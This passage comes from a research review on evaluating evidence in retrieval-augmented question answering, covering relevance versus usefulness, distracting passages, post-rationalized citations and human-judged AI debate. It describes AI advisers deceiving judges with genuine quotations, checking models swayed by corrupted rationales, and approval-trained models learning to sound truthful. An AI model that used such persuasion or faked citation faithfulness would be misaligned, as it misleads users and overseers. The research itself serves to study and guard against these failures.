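Convincing a model is only useful if the answer is right. Salemi and Zamani (2024), in *Evaluating Retrieval Quality in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, proposed eRAG, which gives the model one passage at a time and scores the passage by the quality of the resulting answer:

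score of passage d = E(M(q, {d}), y)

M(q, {d}) is the model's answer to question q from passage d alone, y is the correct answer, and E is the task's usual measure, such as exact match. Averaging the scores of all retrieved passages gives a score for the search.

They compared this average with the model's performance when it had all 50 retrieved passages. They also compared that performance with the share of passages in each search that were labeled relevant, using three kinds of relevance label. The table gives Spearman correlations, which are 1 if two rankings match and 0 if they are unrelated. The searches used BM25. Natural Questions consists of real Google queries.

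| Source of the passage labels | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | FEVER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Rule: the passage contains the answer | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.45 | – |
| A language model, Mistral 7B | 0.03 | 0.17 | −0.01 | 0.03 |
| eRAG | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.39 |

Human labels predicted the model's performance poorly, but the comparison puts them at a disadvantage. The annotators had marked whole Wikipedia pages, and Salemi and Zamani counted every 100-word passage from a marked page as relevant, even if the passage was about something else. eRAG uses the correct answer and the same model whose performance it predicts, which was T5-small, with only 60 million parameters.

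Two other studies found a weak link between relevance and usefulness. *Is Relevance Propagated from Retriever to Generator in RAG?* (2025) reports a small positive correlation that shrinks as the model receives more passages. *Less is More for RAG* (2026) compares relevance scores with answer quality on 2,724 Natural Questions items and concludes that relevance is not a reliable stand-in for usefulness, especially when the model receives five passages instead of one.

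Trappolini, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *Redefining Retrieval Evaluation in the Era of LLMs*, obtained nearly the reverse of the eRAG result. They tested six newer models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, using ten different sets of five passages for each question. These are the Spearman correlations on Natural Questions in the two studies:

| Passage score | Salemi and Zamani | Trappolini and colleagues |
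|---|---|---|
| Share of relevant passages | 0.19 | 0.48 to 0.59 |
| eRAG | 0.60 | 0.31 to 0.41 |

Much of the difference probably comes from how each study defines success. Salemi and Zamani accept any answer that matches the key. Trappolini and colleagues told the models to abstain if the passages did not contain the answer, and counted an answer as correct only if at least one passage was relevant, so a right answer from memory counted as a failure. Under this rule, relevance labels help define success, so they are bound to correlate with it. In addition, half of the passage sets contained nothing relevant, which makes good and bad sets easier to tell apart.

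Claude 3.7 Sonnet, rather than people, assigned most of the relevance labels in the newer study, and it could see the correct answer. The correlations therefore can't settle how much human judgement and machine usefulness disagree. They show that the amount of disagreement depends on whether an unsupported correct answer counts as a success.

### Passages that distract

Relevance labels usually treat all irrelevant passages alike. A person can skip them, but some irrelevant passages mislead a model even when the right one is next to them. Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, measure this by giving a model one irrelevant passage and telling it to abstain if the passage does not contain the answer:

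distracting effect = 1 − P(model abstains | question, passage)

One of their questions asks which film has the song "On the Road Again". The relevant passage names *Honeysuckle Rose*. A distracting passage describes the belief that the song first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II* as incorrect. Given both passages, Falcon-3-3B answered *Smokey and the Bandit II*. Most people would probably have read the distracting passage as a reason to reject that answer.

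Seven models answered 78.5% to 84.1% of Natural Questions items correctly when given only the relevant passage. Adding a passage with a distracting effect above 0.8 lowered accuracy by 5.9 to 11.5 points, while adding one with an effect below 0.2 lowered it by 0.5 to 5.4 points. The largest model, with 70 billion parameters, dropped 5.9 points when given the more distracting passage.

Better search does not solve this problem. Amiraz and colleagues found that irrelevant passages near the top of the results were more distracting than those further down, and that an extra ranking step made the top ones even more distracting. An irrelevant passage that resembles an answer closely enough to rank highly can also mislead the model. In *Evaluating the Utility of Grounding Documents with Reference-Free LLM-based Metrics* (2026), a model answered more accurately from one relevant passage and four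 random ones than from the same relevant passage and the top four search results, although the second set had a higher average relevance score.

Trappolini and colleagues include distraction in their own score. A relevant passage has a utility u equal to the probability that the model answers from it, and an irrelevant one has the same probability with a minus sign. For k passages, the simpler version of their score is

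UDCG = σ((sum of positive u)/k + γ × (sum of negative u)/k)

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) keeps the result between 0 and 1, and γ is 1/3. Take one relevant passage with a utility of 0.9 and four irrelevant ones. If each irrelevant passage has a utility of −0.1, the score is σ(0.153), or 0.54. If each has −0.9, it is σ(−0.06), or 0.49. The share of relevant passages is one in five in both cases. UDCG had the higher correlation with the models' performance in almost all of their tests.

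### When the checking model accepts a false rationale

Some systems ask a language model for an answer and a written explanation, then make a second call to check whether the evidence supports the answer. Zhang and Wu (2026), in *What Do Rationales Communicate?*, tested how the explanation affects the check. They call the explanation a rationale, but a model writes it, unlike the rationales in earlier sections, which are selected from the text.

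The researchers used 400 questions from MuSiQue, HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, all collections of questions meant to require several facts. A DeepSeek model played both roles. The evidence and the proposed answer stayed the same while the rationale changed. The table shows the percentage of outputs that the checking model labelled as supported.

| Rationale shown to the checking model | MuSiQue | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA |
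|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.5 | 97.0 | 93.0 |
| Original | 85.5 | 100.0 | 93.0 |
| Harmless paraphrase | 84.5 | 99.0 | 93.0 |
| Name, date or other key fact swapped | 46.5 | 66.0 | 42.0 |
| Altered to imply another answer | 45.0 | 65.0 | 48.0 |

Removing the original rationale changed accuracy by at most one point, so it hardly helped the model answer. Corrupted rationales changed the verdicts much more than the answers, though on 2WikiMultiHopQA the version that implied another answer lowered accuracy from 77% to 60%. The instructions had told the model to check the rationale, but corrupted rationales still changed 10% to 22% of the verdicts without that instruction.

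It can be reasonable to reject a correct answer that comes with a false explanation, because the output contains a false statement. When Zhang and Wu asked for separate verdicts on the answer and the rationale on HotpotQA, the model labeled the answer supported in 90% of the cases with a swapped fact, but labeled the rationale faithful to the evidence in 12%.

They also compared the model's verdicts with a human annotator's on 50 items. The annotator saw the question, evidence, answer and rationale, but not the model's verdict or the item's group, and labelled each output as supported, unsupported or unclear.

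| Group of items | Number | Model accepted | Annotator accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted rationale, rejected by the model | 20 | 0 | 1 |
| Corrupted rationale, accepted by the model | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Original rationale | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| Harmless paraphrase | 10 | 9 | 8 |

In the second group, the annotator accepted one item and labelled the other nine unsupported or unclear. Zhang and Wu picked these ten for diagnosis because the model had accepted them despite the corruption, so neither this result nor the overall agreement of 74% estimates how often models accept explanations that people reject. The result does show that a model can accept an explanation that a person with the same evidence does not. In a separate human pass over the 50 items, the labels matched this annotator's on 88%.

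DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, changed its verdict in only 2% to 8% of cases when given a corrupted rationale. Zhang and Wu suggest that it checks the answer against the evidence and mostly disregards the rationale. Such a model is harder to mislead, but its approval is weak evidence that the explanation is true.

### When the model may already know the answer

Several problems with small readers also affect language models. Glockner and colleagues answered many MultiRC items with a simple rule that counts shared words, and a line that only repeats the question can still help a passage rank first. Scoring passages with the answer key still favours text that leads to the right answer, whether or not the text supports that answer.

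What changes most is how much the reader knows beforehand. A small reader could also fill gaps from its training, but a current language model can answer many factual questions without any passage. Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Specific Utility for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, therefore measure a passage by the improvement it brings:

u(d; L, q) = Acc(L(q, d)) − Acc(L(q, ∅))

The usefulness u of passage d to model L on question q is the model's accuracy on q with the passage minus its accuracy with no passage. The passage is useful to that model if u is above zero.

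By this definition, only about half of the passages that people had marked as relevant in Natural Questions and MS MARCO, a collection of Bing queries, were useful to any given model. The models also benefited from many passages that no annotator had marked. The researchers read these passages and found that most did help to answer the question. The annotators may never have seen them.

The table gives the percentage of Natural Questions items that each model answered correctly.

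| Passages in the input | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.2 | 24.7 | 30.4 | 34.5 |
| Top 20 search results | 58.1 | 58.4 | 60.7 | 64.1 |
| Marked as relevant by people | 70.5 | 67.3 | 71.6 | 73.6 |
| Useful to this model | 80.3 | 78.6 | 80.7 | 82.2 |

The passages people judged relevant beat the search results by about 9 to 12 points, so human judgments of relevance are still a good guide to what helps the model. The further gain of 9 to 11 points in the last row is an upper limit, because finding those passages, like finding silver evidence, required the correct answer.

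The definition also explains part of the disagreement with people. If a model answers correctly without a passage, no passage can improve its accuracy, so even a perfect one has a utility of zero. The models did this on 25% to 36% of the questions in Natural Questions. If those questions have as many marked passages as the others, they account for at least half of the marked passages that were not useful. On MS MARCO, where the models answered fewer questions correctly without a passage, they account for roughly 40%.

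Zhang and colleagues suspect that the models had trouble understanding the remaining passages. The marked passages that helped a model had lower perplexity, meaning that the model could predict their wording more easily. Stronger models also made better use of the passages people had marked on questions they could not answer alone.

Each model did best with its own useful passages, next best with those people had marked, and worst with those selected for another model. Prior knowledge probably contributes here too, since a list made for Qwen contains nothing for the questions Qwen could already answer and so can't help Llama with them. This may be why usefulness transfers poorly between models, whereas Amiraz and colleagues found that the same passages tend to distract different models. When the models had to select their own useful passages from the search results, the best method for each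 model reached an F1 of only 50 to 54.

The value of a passage therefore depends on the measure. Suppose a model can give Abraham Lincoln's birth date without a passage, and also answers correctly when given a passage with that date or one with his son's. If the model is instructed to abstain when a passage lacks the answer, it abstains with a probability of 0.05 for the first passage and 0.90 for the second. These probabilities are invented.

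| Passage | eRAG | Improvement over no passage | Trappolini and colleagues' utility | Would it support the answer for a person? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lincoln's birth date | 1 | 0 | 0.95 | Yes |
| His son's birth date | 1 | 0 | −0.10 | No |

The utility with abstention distinguishes the two passages, partly because a relevance label sets its sign, but eRAG and the improvement in accuracy do not. Testing on invented facts, as Schuster and colleagues did, also removes the effect of memory but cannot show how a model treats evidence about things it already knows.

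A model's memory can also override good evidence. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) reports that models with web search often found relevant pages but answered from the short previews without opening them. These answers were more likely to be out of date and to carry citations that did not support them. Giving the models the relevant evidence directly reduced the errors but did not eliminate them. Measurements inside the models showed that the answer based on the evidence could lead at first, then lose to an outdated remembered answer in the final layers. The same passage might therefore convince a person while the model gave a different answer.

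## Showing extracted sentences to users as explanations

A user who sees sentences beside an answer can take them as evidence that the answer is correct, or as an explanation of why the model gave it. Suppose a system answers "Tom" to "Whose dog ate the cake?" and shows sentences saying that Tom owns Biscuit and that Biscuit ate the cake. These sentences prove the answer, but the model may have picked "Tom" only because he is the only man in the story.

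*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* notes that people can read highlighted text as a summary, where the model first cut the text down to its important parts and then decided from those, or as a justification, where the model decided first and then selected text to support the decision. A label such as "Evidence" fits both readings. The difference matters to someone disputing a decision, because the objection that the model ignored an important sentence holds only if the model decided from the selected text.

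### What "faithful by construction" guarantees

Jain and colleagues' system, FRESH, first selects text from a passage and then predicts an answer from that text alone. They call the selected text faithful by construction because the answering model never receives the rest of the passage. This guarantee holds however complicated the answering model is, and even if the importance scores used to select the text poorly explain the model that produced them.

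But it covers only the last step. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that their approach cannot readily explain why it selected a particular piece of text, or how the answering model used it. In the cake example, the selecting part could read the whole story, choose "Tom" because he is the only man, and pass on the sentence about his dog because that sentence reliably leads the answering model to output "Tom". The answering model would be relying on the sentence, but the system would already have chosen "Tom" for a different reason.

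*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* calls this a dominant selector and illustrates it with an invented film review: "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." Suppose a model has learned to associate "Iran" with negative reviews, and its selector has learned to copy human markings. People would not mark "Iran" as a reason, so the selector passes "disappointed" to the answering model, which labels the review negative. Changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" would reverse the prediction. Someone checking the model for prejudice would see only a harmless word, and the selection would score well against human annotations.

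The same paper tests whether selections carry information apart from their words by having a classifier predict the model's decision from only the positions of the selected words. On film reviews, where guessing gives 50%, the classifier was right 69.1% of the time for the selector by Lei and colleagues and 54.2% for FRESH. On news articles with four possible topics, where guessing gives 25%, it was right 41.4% of the time for Lei and colleagues' selector and 35.4% for FRESH. The positions therefore contained some information about the decision, as in the private codes described earlier, although the test does not prove that the answering models used that information.

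The paper proposes reversing the order, in a design it calls predict-select-verify:

1. The reader answers from the full text.
2. An extractor looks for sentences that support this answer.
3. The reader answers again from those sentences alone, and the system accepts them only if the answer stays the same.

Because the model answers from the full text before the sentences are selected, the selection cannot influence the answer or reduce accuracy. The user learns that these sentences are enough to lead the model to its answer, but the model may have considered other parts of the text too.

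Extracted sentences may not be enough to explain an answer to a person. If the model guesses "Tom" from the sentence about his dog, that sentence passes the check even though it doesn't mention the cake. Many selections can pass, so the paper adds a requirement from research on human explanations that the evidence should show why the model chose one answer over a particular alternative. To explain why it chose Tom rather than Nina, the evidence would have to include the sentence about who owns the dog, and the sentence about who baked the cake would be irrelevant.

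### Citations added after the answer

Language models that cite their sources raise the same problem. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation correct if the cited document supports the statement, and faithful if the document also had a causal effect on the statement. A model that knows the capital of Germany from training can write "Berlin" and then cite a document that happens to agree, and the citation will look exactly like a faithful one. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalization. Some systems do it by design, writing the answer first and then searching for sources.

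One experiment examined the citations of Command R+, a model that cites as it writes and that its developer, Cohere, trained to give answers grounded in documents. The researchers took a few words from one of its answers, added them to the end of another document, and asked the question again. Among the new answers that repeated the original statement, 12% cited the altered document when it was chosen at random, 57% when the model had identified it as relevant but not cited it, and 55% when the model had cited it for something else.

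Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a smaller model, Qwen2.5 7B, and added a control:

attributable rate = P(cites the passage | words added) − P(cites the passage | no words added)

The control matters most for passages that the answer already cites elsewhere. When Khan and Bhuyan counted a citation anywhere in the answer, the model had cited all of these passages before the change and cited 79% to 90% of them after it, so the high rate afterward is not evidence that the change caused the citations. For relevant passages that the model had not cited for the statement, the attributable rate was 14.0% on Natural Questions, 14.8% and 9.1% on two other collections based on Wikipedia, and 2.9% on one based on web pages.

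In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. Khan and Bhuyan added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but now cited the plot summary, although the article about Ledger was still there.

They also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers. On Natural Questions, the agents' rates were between 12.8% and 14.7%, about the same as the original model's. The experiment would probably have detected a change of seven percentage points, so rewarding correct answers did not make citations much more faithful. The rates in this study are lower than in the earlier one, but the two studies chose the added words and counted the results differently, so the difference does not show that Qwen's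 citations are more faithful than Command R+'s.

Both experiments show that a model can cite a text because it contains matching words, but they are weaker evidence that the answer came from memory. After the change, the cartoon summary contained the words about Ledger, so the model may have used them when it wrote the second answer. Wallat and colleagues acknowledge that their test assumes the added text does not alter how the model reaches its answer.

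In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) looked inside Llama 3.1 8B instead of relying on its outputs alone. They asked it simple questions, such as what the capital of Uganda is, once with a document that gave the answer and once with an irrelevant one. They then copied internal values from one run to the other and measured how this changed the model's tendency to begin a citation. Copying the values at the word "Uganda" in the question had a strong effect, even though the question was the same in both runs. The values where the model produced the answer were not among the most influential.

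This suggests that the model cites a document partly because it contains a name from the question, and that this process runs alongside the one that produces the answer. A matching name is often a good sign when there is one document and one fact to find. On HotpotQA, where the model has to cite several documents, it cited exactly the required ones for only 0.1% of questions. Strengthening the parts of the model involved in citing raised this to 2.4%. The findings come from one small model and may not apply to larger ones.

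A citation added after the model has answered can still help someone who only wants to know whether Berlin is the capital of Germany, as long as the document supports the claim. But it misleads anyone who takes it as proof that the model used the document. Wallat and colleagues suggest that developers change the relevant fact in the cited document and see whether the model changes its answer or uses other evidence. If it gives the same answer with the same citation, the citation was not faithful.

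### Real quotations for a false answer

An extracted sentence can be genuine and convincing even when the answer it supports is false. Perez and colleagues found that a single well-chosen sentence roughly doubled how often people picked a wrong option. One proposed safeguard is to show people evidence for competing answers.

*Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi et al., 2022) tested this on QuALITY, a collection of questions about long texts, mostly science fiction stories of about 5,000 words. Each question had one correct answer and one tempting wrong one. Professional writers read the story, wrote a short argument for one of the answers, and chose one to three quotations to support it. Online workers then had 90 seconds to choose an answer. All could look at the story. Some also saw the quotations for both answers, and others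 saw the arguments as well.

The table gives their accuracy in per cent. The rows separate the questions by how the researchers had chosen the wrong answer.

| Why the wrong answer was tempting | Story only | Story and quotations | Story, quotations and arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers in a hurry often picked it | 70.2 | 74.0 | 71.2 |
| Readers of the full story called it the best distractor | 62.5 | 72.3 | 67.7 |
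| Both | 68.0 | 73.3 | 71.7 |

The quotations helped by 3.8 to 9.8 points and reduced the median time from 69 to 54 seconds. The arguments added nothing. In a follow-up survey, 21 of 91 workers said they had ignored the arguments, often because they found them misleading.

The amount of evidence may also have influenced workers. Among those who saw quotations without arguments, each extra quotation for an answer raised the share who chose it by 2.8 percentage points. An extractor that returns more sentences for its answer could therefore lead more people to choose that answer, even if the extra sentences add no support for it.

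Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, added a reply to each argument, with further quotations. One example shows how a real quotation can be used to support a wrong answer. In the story, an alien ship has captured some people, and its computer says its masters will be displeased if the captives arrive damaged. The question is what the ship's main concern is. The correct answer is to deliver the captives unharmed to its masters, and the wrong one is to deliver them unharmed to bounty hunters. The writers defending the two answers quoted the same line. The one defending the wrong answer argued that bounty hunters typically want their captives unharmed, so the masters were probably bounty hunters. The reply was that the story never mentions bounty hunters.

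This study had 16 judges, selected for their performance in a pilot. They had up to five minutes for each judgement and could abstain. They were right 74.8% of the time and wrong 17.5% when they saw only quotations, compared with 72.2% and 20.7% when they also saw arguments and replies. When the researchers increased the penalty for wrong answers, judges in both groups abstained more and were wrong in only 13% to 14% of cases. The arguments made no significant difference under either scoring rule.

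### Debates that did help

Later experiments had better results with stories from the same collection. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, hid the story from the judges, who saw only the debaters' arguments and short quotations. Most debaters were university students with competitive debating experience. Judges could ask questions and continue for as many rounds as they liked, though extra rounds slightly lowered their score. For comparison, other sessions had a single adviser, assigned to defend the correct answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half. Judges were right in 84% of the debates and 74% of the sessions with one adviser.

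Debate helped judges less when the debaters were less skilled. When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, judges were right 78% of the time with debate and 80% with one adviser. GPT-4 quoted less from the stories and often repeated quotations it had already used. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues got better results from a newer model, GPT-4 Turbo, by generating 16 versions of each argument and keeping the most persuasive. Human judges who could not read the story were right 88% of the time with debate, 78% with one adviser and 60% with no help.

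| Study | Access to the story | Form of debate | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one round | 90 seconds | Arguments without replies | The same quotations, no arguments |
| Parrish and colleagues, two rounds | Up to 5 minutes | One reply to each argument | Quotations from both sides, no arguments |
| Michael and colleagues | None | As many rounds as the judge wants | One adviser, right half the time |
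| Khan and colleagues | None | Three rounds | One adviser, right half the time |

Michael and colleagues suggest that their debates worked because they had no fixed length, the judge could ask questions, and the judge had to rely on the debaters. Khan and colleagues' results make the first two explanations less likely, because their debates always had three rounds and judges were equally accurate whether or not they could ask questions. Hiding the story probably matters more, since a judge who can search it needs the debaters less.

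The studies also used different comparison groups. Parrish and colleagues compared debate with quotations from both sides, which were already helpful, while the later studies compared it with hearing only one side. All four results are compatible if evidence for both answers helps people, and written arguments add little once people have that evidence and can read the story.

A system that displays sentences only for its own answer resembles the single adviser in the study by Michael and colleagues. Human advisers who defended the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time, and they could do so without misquoting anything. In 52% of the mistakes judges made with one adviser, the judge had failed to get key evidence from an adviser defending the wrong answer. Judges did better with debates, although the quotations in debates revealed less of the story on average (3.5%) than those in sessions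 with one adviser (5.8%).

When Khan and colleagues made debaters more persuasive, language models acting as judges became more accurate, but making single advisers more persuasive made the judges less accurate. Both results depended on quotations the judge could trust. A program checked each quotation and marked it as verified only if it matched the story exactly. Khan and colleagues warn that without such a check, a debater could invent a version of the story in which the wrong answer is right.

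Newer experiments test debate on subjects people already have opinions about. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports that people judged claims about COVID-19 more accurately after a debate between two AI systems than after advice from one. The benefit was largest for people with mainstream beliefs. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before a debate to 57.6% after it, a significant gain. The paper also reports that the benefit carried over to related topics, where accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the p-value for that increase was 1.0, so it does not support the claim.

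### Training a model to earn approval

Developers can also train a model directly on whether people approve of its evidence. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes an early example, DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter language model GopherCite. It answered questions with word-for-word quotations from web pages, and its training rewarded the answers and quotations that people preferred. Raters judged its responses to be high quality for 80% of a set of factual questions from Natural Questions and 67% of a set that called for longer explanations. When the model declined to answer the third of questions where its confidence was lowest, these figures rose to 90% and 80%.

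This comes close to training the model to convince people, and it worked by that standard. But the raters judged whether the quotation supported the answer, and a web page can support a false answer. Menick and colleagues make this point after testing the model on questions designed to elicit common misconceptions.

Michael and colleagues warn more generally that if people cannot tell true answers from false ones, training a model on their approval teaches it to sound truthful. The researchers designed the single adviser as a worst case of such training. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* goes further and treats the pursuit of convincing explanations as an ethical problem. A user wants to understand the decision, but a system designed to persuade serves a different goal, which does the most harm when the decision is wrong.

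### Trust in citations that do not support the claim

Citations can affect trust even if nobody reads them. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), Ding and colleagues showed people a chatbot's answers with zero, one or five citations. Some citations were relevant and others were random. People reported more trust in answers with citations, even random ones. Those who checked the citations reported less trust.

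The study measured people's stated trust, not whether they accepted false answers. Irons and colleagues did measure acceptance, and found that people accepted far fewer wrong answers when shown paragraphs from the source than when shown a language model's explanation. Evidence that users read seems to make them more careful, while a citation they don't open seems mainly to make an answer more credible. The two studies used different tasks, so this interpretation is plausible but not established.

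### Choosing and reporting measures

The right measure depends on what the sentences are for.

| Use of the sentences | Main measure | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Input for another model | The reader's accuracy on the sentences alone | Whether people would accept them |
| A guide for someone who will read the text | Recall against annotated evidence, with the number of sentences | Whether they convince anyone |
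| Support for an answer | How often people accept right answers and reject wrong ones | Whether the model used them |
| An account of the model's behaviour | Sufficiency and comprehensiveness, or tests that change the evidence | Whether the answer is true |

Good results with users cannot replace a test of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the model worked. They also argue against calling a method simply faithful or unfaithful, since nearly every method fails on some input. A developer could instead report how faithful the evidence is for a particular model, task and type of question.

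In user tests, an overall accuracy figure can hide the errors that matter most. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and two extractors supply the evidence.

| | Extractor A | Extractor B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers that users accept | 76 of 80 | 68 of 80 |
| Wrong answers that users accept | 12 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Correct judgements in total | 84 | 84 |

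Users are equally accurate with both extractors, but they accept three times as many wrong answers with extractor A. That extractor might be acceptable for finding a film to watch but dangerous for checking a drug dose.

A useful report would give all the scores for the same set of sentences: the reader's accuracy with the full text and with the evidence, precision and recall against annotators, sufficiency and comprehensiveness, and the two acceptance rates for users. It would also include results for random sentences of the same length and for the question alone. Without those controls, a high score may come from what the model or the user already knew. Khan and Bhuyan's passages show that a result can be misleading without its control.

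### Checking a sentence in its context

Most users cannot test faithfulness, but they can check whether the text supports the answer. Software can help by matching quotations exactly against the source, as in the debates by Khan and colleagues, which catches invented or altered quotations. In the one-round study by Parrish and colleagues, workers could click on a quotation to go to the highlighted passage in the story. Michael and colleagues listed the quotations in the order they appeared in the story, which helped judges see how the events fitted together.

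With a link to the source, users can read the text around an extracted sentence. For "He stalks Mary many ways", they can look back to find out who "he" is. In other cases, the surrounding text may show that the writer is reporting a belief in order to reject it. Users can then check whether each part of the answer appears in the text. A search for "bounty" would have shown that the answer about the alien ship was wrong, although a search for "masters" would have found plenty of apparent support.

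Looking for evidence against the answer also helps, but few users will do it unless the interface makes it easy. An extractor can select sentences for the strongest competing answer just as it does for the model's own, and the system can show both. Users should also be able to leave a question undecided. In the debates by Khan and colleagues, setting aside judgements with less than 75% confidence left 65% of the questions, and judges were right on 94% of those.

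None of these studies isolates the effect of the link to the source. Parrish and colleagues, for example, gave the link to everyone who saw quotations.

### Whether to show the sentences at all

The best argument for showing extracted sentences is that users can check them without trusting the model. Without evidence, users would have to check the answer against the whole text, which they may not have time to read. Quotations made workers in the one-round study faster and more accurate, even though half of the quotations supported wrong answers. Extracted sentences can help in this way even if they aren't faithful to how the model reached its answer. For example, a sentence that proves Tom's dog ate the cake lets users confirm that answer even if the model guessed it.

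The case against showing extracted sentences is strongest when users see evidence for only one answer and cannot or will not open the source. They are then at the same disadvantage as someone who hears from only one adviser, and the quotations may make them more confident in a wrong answer. People may also take the sentences as the model's reasons, however the sentences are labelled. This is a serious risk where someone has to account for how a decision was made, as in Jacovi and Goldberg's example of a judge who relies on a prediction about reoffending.

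For ordinary question answering, the evidence favours showing the sentences under a label such as "Passages that may support this answer", with links to the source and the best evidence for a competing answer. Developers should not use a heading such as "Why the model chose this answer", even if users find the sentences convincing, unless the system has passed separate tests of faithfulness on the same model and the same kind of question.
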